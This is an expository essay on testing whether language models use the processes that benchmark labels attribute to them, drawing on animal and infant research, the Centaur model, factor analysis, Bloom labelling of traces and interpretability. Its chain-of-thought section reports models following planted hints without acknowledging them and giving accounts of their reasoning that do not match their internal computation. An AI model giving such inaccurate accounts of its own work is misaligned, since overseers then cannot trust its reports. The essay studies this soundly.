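Suppose an evaluator has made these checks and the label is correct, so nobody can do the task properly without the operation the label names. A model may still have reached its right answers through a shortcut. A right answer is evidence for the labelled process only if that process was more likely than the alternatives to produce it.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, makes this exact. If *H*₁ and *H*₂ are two processes that a model might be using, then after a right answer

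*P*(*H*₁ | right) / *P*(*H*₂ | right) = [*P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂)] × [*P*(right | *H*₁) / *P*(right | *H*₂)]

The prior odds, *P*(*H*₁) / *P*(*H*₂), express how plausible the first process was relative to the second before the test. The last ratio compares how often each process would get the item right. If they would succeed equally often, the ratio is 1 and a right answer doesn't change the odds, however difficult the item is.

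### An invented example with two graphs

In the knowledge-graph task of finding the node with the most incoming edges, a model could count the arrows that point at each node. It could also use a shortcut and pick the name that appears most often in the list of edges, on either side of an arrow. The graphs and success rates here are invented.

In the graph A→C, B→C, D→C, C→A, three arrows point at C, and C is also the name that appears most often. Counting incoming arrows and the shortcut of picking the most frequent name both give C. In the graph A→B, A→C, A→D, B→C, two arrows point at C, but A appears three times, so counting gives C and the shortcut gives A. The second graph is a discriminating item, one for which two candidate processes predict different answers.

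Suppose counting gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time on both graphs, allowing for slips, while the shortcut gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time on the first graph and 5 per cent on the second. The last two columns give the probability that the model is counting, starting from prior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1.

| Observation | Probability if the model counts | Probability if it uses the shortcut | Counting, from a prior of 0.5 | Counting, from a prior of 0.1 |
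|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer on the first graph | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Right answer on the second graph | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Wrong answer on the second graph | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

More items like the first graph add evidence slowly. Even if the model's errors were independent, 55 right answers in a row on such items would provide only as much evidence as one right answer on the second graph.

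Which wrong answer the model gives also matters. On the second graph, the shortcut predicts A, so that answer is strong evidence for the shortcut. D fits neither process, so it provides little evidence about which one the model used. A model that answers D may have misread the list.

A total score can hide this. If 90 items in a benchmark resemble the first graph and 10 resemble the second, a model that uses the shortcut will average 81.5 out of 100. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the model counts edges fairly well, although it would fail almost every item that required counting.

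The figure of 0.95 also depends on having only two candidate processes. A third process, which subtracts each node's outgoing edges from its incoming ones and picks the node with the highest result, answers C on both graphs. If all three processes start out equally likely and this one also succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the probability of counting after a right answer on the second graph is only 0.49. To separate counting from subtraction, the evaluator needs another item, such as A→C, B→C, C→A, C→D, where counting gives C and subtraction gives D. The evaluator can use such items to rule out only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

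### Controls from research on animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem, so they have become good at finding test items on which different strategies give different answers. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a talk at a 2025 machine-learning conference, argues that AI researchers should borrow these psychologists' methods.

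Her best-known example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. People suspected his trainer was signaling to him, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away, and an official inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested Hans with questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. A horse that could calculate would still get these right, but Hans failed. He also failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that Hans was watching for small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping.

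All of Hans's earlier correct answers were real, but asking him a thousand more sums in the usual way would have added almost no evidence of how he got them. The inquiry had ruled out a dishonest trainer, but not a questioner who gave the answer away without knowing it.

Mitchell's other main example shows that a good control can be disputed. In a 2007 study, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and afterward the infants nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might just have liked the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce only in the episode with the unhelpful puppet, infants preferred that puppet. When it bounced in both episodes, infants chose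 each puppet about half the time.

This is strong evidence for the bouncing explanation only if the infants could see that the climber had a goal. Hamlin, who led the original study, replied that small changes in the new version might have kept them from seeing it. If so, they failed because of those changes, and the test could not show whether they preferred helpers. In 2024, researchers in 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference for the helper.

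Mitchell applied the same approach to AI with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each test one simple idea, such as the difference between horizontal and vertical. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Mitchell's group asked people and several 2025 models for the rule as well as the finished grid. When their grid was correct, people stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time, and the models about 70 per cent.

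In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, OpenAI's o3 stated a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to give the correct new grid. Google's Gemini stated a rule about the numbers representing colours in the text version of the puzzle. Its rule fitted the examples, but its new grid was wrong. Checking only the new grids would therefore reveal the problem with Gemini's rule but not the one with o3's. This comparison assumes that the models used the rules they stated. Mitchell reports that the stated rules nearly always matched the models' grids, whether the grids were right or wrong, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

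Mitchell also wants researchers to vary their test items, study a model's errors as closely as its successes, and publish results that don't support their hypothesis. She says the argument about infants took years of experiments and replies, and that this kind of exchange is rare in AI, where conferences often dismiss repeated studies as "incremental".

### What Centaur's predictions show

Centaur, the language model trained on human choices, is scored on how well it predicts what people choose, whether or not they choose well. This raises a similar question about whether a good match with human behaviour is evidence of a human process.

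Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 60,092 participants, in work that Nature published in 2025. They trained it on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. For each choice, they took minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what the person actually chose. The average over all choices is the negative log-likelihood, and lower figures are better.

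Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models psychologists designed for particular experiments. If the scores use natural logarithms, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, and the psychologists' models about 0.57. Centaur also kept its lead when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they tested it on a gambling task with three options after training it on tasks with two.

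One comparison by Binz and colleagues comes closer to testing process. In the two-step task, a person chooses a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then looks for treasure where it lands. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure. Others also take into account which spaceship usually goes to which planet, which is called model-based learning. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, some of its runs looked like the first strategy, some like the second and some like a mixture, as people's do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the pattern of human behaviour in this task, including its weaknesses, but points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for evaluating the first choice in the model-based way.

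We would expect these results if Centaur worked as people do, but also if it had learned the statistical patterns in people's choices, so they do little to distinguish the two possibilities. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that did not come from people. The paper calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

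Binz and colleagues found that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy but managed only 35 per cent for an artificial player with similar statistics. People's own predictions show a similar gap. This suggests that Centaur has learned something specific to people. But a system that had learned people's habits without sharing their thought processes could show the same gap.

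Other researchers then looked for cases where the explanations predict different results. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted people's choices much better than the psychologists' models. But Centaur could have inferred the missing information from the rest of the text. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made more drastic changes to the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best.

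| Condition | What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | Only the record of what happened and what the person chose | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instruction | The same record, after an order always to output the letter J | 4 of 4 |
| No context | Only the choices themselves | 2 of 4 |

If Centaur had followed the misleading instruction, it would have predicted J every time and matched people's choices poorly. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

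The clearest evidence for the second part of this conclusion comes from the condition with no context, in which Centaur beat the psychologists' models on two tasks without any information about what the person was choosing between. Its lead on those tasks is therefore very weak evidence that it weighed the options as a person would.

The test with the misleading instruction is less decisive. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, and the record still showed participants choosing other letters despite the instruction to choose J. Even a system that fully understood the instruction could notice that the participant was ignoring it and predict another letter. The first choice in each record would be a better test, because Centaur would have no earlier choices to use.

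Centaur also did significantly worse in all three conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed or replaced. Press coverage omitted this result. Neuroscience News' *Cognitive Illusion* describes the instruction as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur kept choosing the "correct answers". Liu and Ding's instruction was about the letter J, and they measured how closely Centaur matched people's choices, not whether its answers were correct.

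Sometimes a right answer is evidence that a model does not use a human process. Science (2025) reported that critics had found Centaur could recall far more digits than a model of human memory should. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues got it to recall up to 256, whereas people usually manage about seven. Both Centaur and a person would pass a five-digit test, so that test could not reveal a difference between their memories. But a system that remembered as people do would fail with 256 digits, so Centaur's success shows that its memory works differently.

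### Does different behaviour show a different process?

Bowers's argument relies on an asymmetry that Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) state as a general rule in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* They say that differences between the behaviour of models and people imply different underlying mechanisms, but similarities do not imply a shared mechanism. Their experiment is a good test of this rule.

They studied choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. In the theory they used, a person gives each option the value

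*u* = α_Q *q* − α_P *p*

where *q* is quality, *p* is price, and the two α's are the weights the person puts on each. Suppose a fancy jar of jam is three points better and costs two pounds more. If both weights are 1, the difference in value is 3 − 2 = 1, and the person buys the fancy jar. If the weight on price doubles, the difference is 3 − 4 = −1, and the person buys the standard one. According to the theory, the situation changes the weights. In an organic farm shop people think of jam as a treat and care more about quality, while in a convenience store they think of it as a staple and care more about price.

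Sun and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between products, with either a cue that suggested a treat, such as having just earned a small reward, or one that suggested a routine purchase. The whole dataset had about 140,000 trials. Every model chose the better product more often after the treat cues, on average more than twice as often. This is what the theory predicts for people.

But a model could produce the same result without changing how it weighs price and quality, if the word "treat" gave the expensive option a fixed bonus. To tell these explanations apart, Sun and colleagues varied the price and quality of the better product in small steps and measured how strongly each model responded. If the cue changes the weights as it does in people, it should make the model less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. A fixed bonus would not change either sensitivity.

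They could measure this in ten of the models, with five types of cue. Of the 50 combinations, 13 showed both changes that the theory predicts, six showed both in the opposite direction, and 31 showed one but not the other. If each sensitivity had been equally likely to go up or down, about 12 or 13 combinations would have matched the theory by chance. A study that recorded only which product the models bought would have found them reliably human-like and missed that the two predicted changes occurred together about as often as expected by chance.

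The second half of the rule is correct, since different processes can produce the same behaviour. The first half holds only under conditions that are hard to meet. Two people may weigh price against quality in the same way and still buy different jam because one is richer. A difference in behaviour could come from the process, its settings, or the conditions of the test. It is strong evidence against a shared process only if that process would rarely have produced it under the same conditions.

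Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory and with earlier studies that used different questions. They did not run the experiment on people, so some of the mismatch could come from the theory or the wording. They acknowledge both limits. For one type of cue, which practically told the model to think about enjoying the product, all four Qwen 3 models showed the human-like pattern when they wrote out their reasoning first but not when they answered directly. The results are good evidence that these models don't reliably change how they weigh considerations as the theory says people do, but weaker evidence that they have a different decision mechanism from people.

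### Whether tasks with the same label rise and fall together

Discriminating items test one process in one system. Researchers can also compare the scores of many models to test whether a label groups tasks that belong together. If "reasoning" names a single ability, models that do well on one reasoning test should usually do well on others. Huber and Niklaus averaged scores by level without checking for this pattern.

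Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, collected the scores of more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by human ability, such as understanding, analysis and summarising, then ranked the models on each benchmark. Their main analysis covers only the 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because larger models tend to do better at everything, which would have made unrelated benchmarks look similar.

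For each pair of benchmarks they calculated Spearman's correlation *r*, which is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. They converted this to a distance, *d* = √(2(1 − *r*)), and grouped the closest benchmarks by computer. The distances in the table follow from the correlations they report.

| Label | Benchmarks | Correlation | Distance |
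|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | OpenBookQA and RACE | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Mathematical reasoning | GSM8K and MATH | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Coding | HumanEval and MBPP | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Multilingual ability | Flores and TyDiQA | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Common-sense reasoning | SIQA and HellaSwag | 0.20 | 1.26 |
| Common-sense reasoning | SIQA and PIQA | 0.06 | 1.37 |

Some labels matched the groups much better than others. Most of the benchmarks for understanding fell into one group and most of those for analysis into another, but the three summarising benchmarks each fell into a different group. A model's rank on SIQA, which asks about social situations, barely predicted its rank on PIQA, which asks for the most sensible solution to a practical problem, although both are labelled "common-sense reasoning".

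The benchmark groups also changed with model size. Among the 30 models with 10 to 20 billion parameters, the benchmarks for using knowledge formed a single group, while those for understanding no longer grouped together. Zan and colleagues suggest that abilities appear and disappear as models grow. With only 30 models, some of these changes could be due to chance. The paper also contradicts itself about the smaller models, calling their use of knowledge stable in the introduction and unstable in the results.

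*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* used a much larger sample, 4,395 models, with scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Scores on nearly all the tasks rose and fell together to some degree. Their average correlation was 0.64, or 0.48 after the analysis removed the effect of model size. The thesis then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. A standard analysis found one factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks share.

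The thesis argues that this factor mostly reflects model size. Its alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size as a separate variable and also converts the scores. Apart from constants for each task, the conversion is

*B*′ = log[(*B* − *c*) / (1 − *B*)]

where *B* is the score and *c* is the score from guessing. It stretches out differences near the top of the scale. On a task with two options, going from 90 to 95 per cent counts about twice as much as going from 70 to 75. With both changes, the single large factor gave way to three that accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variation.

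Nearly all of this change came from converting the scores, since a version of the analysis that converted them but left out model size gave 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change is therefore not good evidence that size had been hiding three separate abilities, and the number of abilities researchers find can depend on how they scale the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* also tested whether its factors could predict scores on a task it had left out. Their predictions had a smaller average error than those of an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64).

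The factors do not follow Bloom's levels either. The first factor is strongest on counting objects, reading a table about penguins, working out dates and recommending films. The counting task is the only one Huber and Niklaus label "remember", so none of the other three shares its label.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates what each item demands on several scales instead of giving it a single label. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o uses 18 detailed rubrics to score every item from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural science. Researchers can then profile a model's abilities and predict how it will do on new items.

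Rating each item on several demands describes mixed tasks better than a single label does. A physics problem might score 4 for quantitative reasoning, 3 for scientific knowledge and 1 for verbal comprehension, while a Bloom label would record only one of its demands. If a model's success falls steadily as the quantitative demands rise, and the ratings predict its results on unseen items, that is good evidence about its ability. The ratings still describe the items, though, and two models that use different methods could have the same profile.

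The pattern of a model's mistakes offers some independent support for broad labels. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models do 38 tasks and then rate their own effort, ability and confidence, among other things, from 1 to 10. The effort rating best predicted wrong answers on tasks that relied on reasoning, while ability and confidence were better predictors on tasks that relied on recall. The difference between reasoning and recall therefore seems to matter for how models fail as well as for how people describe tasks. But a high effort rating does not necessarily mean that the model made an effort, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on what produces the ratings.

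### Three accounts of validity

The conclusions we can draw from correlations like these depend on what construct validity requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* compares three accounts of it from psychology. The right-hand column shows how each applies to a benchmark of "analyse" tasks.

| Account | What researchers have to show | What a high score could then support |
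|---|---|---|
| Causal (Borsboom, 2004) | The property exists, and differences in it cause differences in the scores | Something inside the model that deserves the name "analysis" produces its results |
| Inferential (Messick, 1989, and later Kane) | Evidence and stated assumptions justify each conclusion that people draw from the scores | Whichever conclusions the evidence covers, for example that the model can sort legal documents |
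| Nomological (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) | The scores relate to other scores as a theory of the property predicts | The word "analyse" fits the model in the sense that the theory gives it |

The causal account comes closest to the process claim, though a property that causes the scores need not be a particular sequence of operations. The paper considers this account too demanding for language models at present. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow abilities, such as adding numbers or recalling facts about Paris, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. The inferential account doesn't require a hidden property to exist, but the paper objects that it gives little help in defining "reasoning".

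The paper therefore prefers the nomological account, in which a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and to test results. It suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The theory predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working-memory scores. Other research suggests that reasoning scores should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a benchmark's scores follow such predictions across many models, researchers have some justification for calling what it measures "reasoning".

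Attempts to match benchmarks to human cognitive abilities have not gone well so far. The thesis on construct validity reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 models into abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit. The version that did fit had only two factors, one of which was common to every benchmark and accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. Either the benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities or the human theory doesn't describe language models. The approach in the paper on nomological networks would usually be to question the benchmarks first. Until the question is settled, that paper's standard does not support using the theory's terms for what those benchmarks measure.

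Denny Borsboom would object even to a network that fitted perfectly, since he wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". The paper replies that if causes exist, they should produce correlations, so checking for correlations is at least a necessary step. This is a fair defence of the method for claims about ability, but Borsboom's objection is decisive for claims about process.

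### Why a shared factor is not a shared process

Factor analysis describes differences between models, not the processes inside any one of them. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 50, 70 and 90 per cent on naming capitals, and 40, 60 and 80 per cent on adding long numbers. The two sets of scores rise together perfectly, so a single factor would account for all of the variation. Yet each model might look up the capitals among stored facts and add the numbers column by column. The scores would then rise together because the larger models had more parameters and more training, which improved both processes.

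Shared ancestry among models can also produce correlations between tasks. The leaderboard used in the thesis listed 4,576 models but only 64 basic designs, and developers often make new models by adjusting existing ones. If one popular model is good at both dates and sarcasm, hundreds of its descendants may be too, which would strengthen the correlation between the two tasks without showing that they have anything in common.

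The models whose scores produced a factor may not share a process even on a single task. Two models with the same high score could use different methods, as the people in Embretson's study of cube folding seemed to do.

Factor analysis can also miss a process that all the models share. If every model found the most popular node in a graph by counting edges, and every model got 95 per cent right, their scores would not vary, so there would be no differences for factor analysis to explain.

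## What reasoning text and internal measurements can show about process

Many processes can produce the same pattern of scores, so researchers have looked for more direct evidence of the process. Some read the reasoning traces that models write before their answers, and others measure what happens inside the network. Both groups have started to use Bloom's labels for what they find.

### Labelling the steps of a trace

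In *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*, Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2026) label each step of a model's reasoning rather than the whole task. They gave seven reasoning models 3,138 mathematics problems, from primary-school to competition level. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, split each reasoning trace into steps and assigned each step a Bloom level. For example, restating that a book has 120 pages counts as "remember", while planning to find how many pages someone has read and then how many are left counts as "analyse".

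Two people labelled 1,633 of the same steps, and their labels agreed very closely with the model's (kappa of about 0.92 and 0.91). But one of the two was an author of the study, and both followed the same written instructions as the model, which were to go only by the words on the page and assume nothing about what they might imply. As with labels on tasks, the agreement shows only that different readers sort the steps in the same way.

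Zoumpoulidi and colleagues nevertheless present the labels as the types of thinking the models use. The table gives the percentage of steps at each level for four of the seven models.

| Level | Phi-4-Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 28.4 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| Understand | 21.0 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 18.8 |
| Apply | 26.9 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 33.4 |
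| Analyse | 10.1 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 12.7 |
| Evaluate | 12.7 | 18.6 | 9.3 | 25.6 |
| Create | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, has by far the largest share of "remember" steps in the table, perhaps partly because it often ends by announcing its answer over and over. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found this when they read some of its traces, which include lines such as "I'll produce answer with final line: The answer is 540." The large share therefore doesn't show that the model solves mathematics problems largely from memory. The researchers suspected that the developer's standing instructions to the model were the cause, but removing these lowered the share of "remember" steps only to 27.6 per cent.

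The labels on those lines are correct under the study's rules, which count restating any information as "remember". The revised taxonomy defines this level more narrowly, as retrieving knowledge from long-term memory, but an answer the model wrote two lines earlier is still in its context. The model might have copied the number, worked it out again, or fallen into a loop it had not learned to end, and the sentence and its label would be the same in each case.

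The profile also depends on which text the labeller reads. After its trace, each model writes a final solution for the user. Across models, "evaluate" made up 18.8 per cent of the steps in the traces but only 5.4 per cent of those in the final solutions. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues expected this because a solution is a summary that leaves out the checking. However, the trace could also be incomplete.

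The labels carry some information about whether an answer is right. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a statistical model to tell correct from incorrect answers using 9,132 traces, half of them with correct answers. Its inputs were the length of the trace, the share of each level, and how often each level followed each of the others. They measured its success by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the statistical model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct trace than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

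The AUC was 0.676 with the Bloom labels and 0.613 with length alone. Out of 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace, the labels would put about six more in the right order. The share of traces that the statistical model classified correctly rose only from 62.3 to 63.1 per cent. The best sign of a correct answer was a move from "apply" to "evaluate". Checking a calculation may catch mistakes, or models may just add a check at the end of problems that are easy for them.

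Duan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BloomEval*, use the levels to grade the reasoning. Their benchmark contains 94,602 mathematics problems. They assign levels to reasoning steps with the help of a list of verbs, such as "recall" for "remember" and "check" for "evaluate". They assume that good reasoning moves up through the levels in order, so they call a skipped level a "hierarchy jump" and a failure to reach the task's level a "hierarchy break". They conclude that models often get correct answers through "cognitively flawed or opaque reasoning paths".

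The paper's own figures make it doubtful that a jump is a flaw. Of the 14 models tested, 12 jumped more often when their answers were correct than when they were wrong. OpenAI's o1-mini jumped in 24.5 per cent of correct cases and 9.5 per cent of incorrect ones. Breaks were associated with wrong answers in every model, but under any theory of reasoning, a trace that stops short of what the problem needs would probably give a wrong answer.

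In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, Grok 3 correctly explained why any convex polygon can be cut into triangles. The explanation was marked as having a jump because it had no written "apply" step. A mathematician might also leave out a step that seemed obvious. Duan and colleagues accept that models may use detailed knowledge without writing it down, in which case the gap would be in the text rather than in the reasoning.

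### Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a trace as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the mechanisms the model used. Gierl had to trust that schoolchildren who thought aloud were reporting their thoughts reasonably completely. With models, researchers can partly test whether a trace is complete by changing something that affects the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

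In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. When a model switched to the option in the hint, they checked whether its reasoning trace acknowledged the hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that pointed to wrong answers. In 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

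Young also measured acknowledgement by searching each trace for telltale phrases and sending unclear traces to a panel of three other models. The table compares the two methods on the same traces. It leaves out the sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the first position and added no text.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
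| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key appears in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is so large partly because the methods count different things. The phrase search counted any trace that mentioned what the professor believes, while Claude judged whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. A trace that mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same wrong option would pass the first test and could fail the second. Results also differ between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8 per cent in Young's, which used more explicit hints. There is therefore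 no single figure for how faithful a model's traces are.

But in every version of the test, many traces left out something that had changed the answer. Suppose a model picks an option because of the professor and writes a trace that uses chemistry to rule out the other three. Someone labelling only the text would record understanding, analysis and perhaps evaluation, but not deference to an expert. The chemistry may also have contributed to the answer, so the omission doesn't prove that the written steps had no effect. But the Bloom profile would still be missing the cause that the experimenter knows about.

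Traces can be unfaithful even without artificial, planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and support it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. Each trace could look like a careful comparison, but a model that had compared the two lengths and reported the result would not answer "yes" to both.

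A model's reasoning trace can help produce its answer even if the model's account of that answer is wrong. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports the effect of inserting sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into a model's trace. With an extreme version of the inserted text, DeepSeek-R1's rate of giving the expected answer fell from 99.7 to 26.4 per cent. But DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted text's influence only 5.1 per cent of the time, and two Qwen models did so 1.0 and 17.9 per cent of the time.

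How much the trace affects the model's answer also depends on the task. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or added mistakes to them, which changed the model's answers much more on some tasks than on others. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so even an accurate trace may cover only part of the process.

All of these tests compare one piece of a model's text with another. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works internally. Researchers have to examine the network itself to learn how it works.

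### Tracing and changing activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can record all of these numbers, but a single one rarely has a clear meaning because most neurons respond to several unrelated things.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The imitation has 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The researchers then graphed how features had increased or reduced each other's activity in producing an answer. Because the graph describes the imitation, they treated it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by changing activations in that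 model.

Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", which it might have memorised as a phrase or worked out in two steps. A graph of the model's internal features showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both processes at once.

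They used the same method to study how the model adds 36 and 59. The model used two paths instead of working from right to left as children learn to do at school. One path estimated the size of the answer, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

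When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This method, which is taught in school, did not match the mechanism they had found. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but learned to do addition separately, because training rewarded correct predictions regardless of how the model made them.

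A Bloom label can fit the answer without revealing this mismatch between the model's explanation and its calculation. Carrying the 1 and combining an estimate with a last digit both count as "apply", because both are procedures. Finding the last digit also depends on a memorised fact about 6 and 9, which could count as "remember".

The last-digit feature also turned up in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature adds last digits, because the researchers could predict the error in a different setting.

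Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that was asked for the cosine of a large number and wrote that it had done a calculation. The researchers found no sign of one inside the model. A labeller reading the trace would have marked that sentence "apply". When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers did find features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64.

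Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The tests on Texas and on last digits are convincing because changing the features had the predicted effect. The evidence that the model doesn't calculate a cosine and never carries the 1 is weaker, because either step could have taken place in the part of the model that the method doesn't capture.

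### Two algorithms for the same sums

Smaller networks are easier to study in full. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, such as 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock. They used 59 numbers, but a 12-hour clock face can illustrate how the two algorithms in the title work.

The clock algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is 300 degrees and 3 is 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is one full turn plus 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

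The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line that runs from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The midpoints of 11 and 2, of 9 and 4, and of every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock lie on the same line. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint.

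The two algorithms make different predictions about the score that a network gives to each possible answer *c* when it adds *a* and *b*:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, which is 30 degrees on a clock face. For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, but the pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. It is about 0.97 for 2 and 3. For 1 and 7 it is 0, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross.

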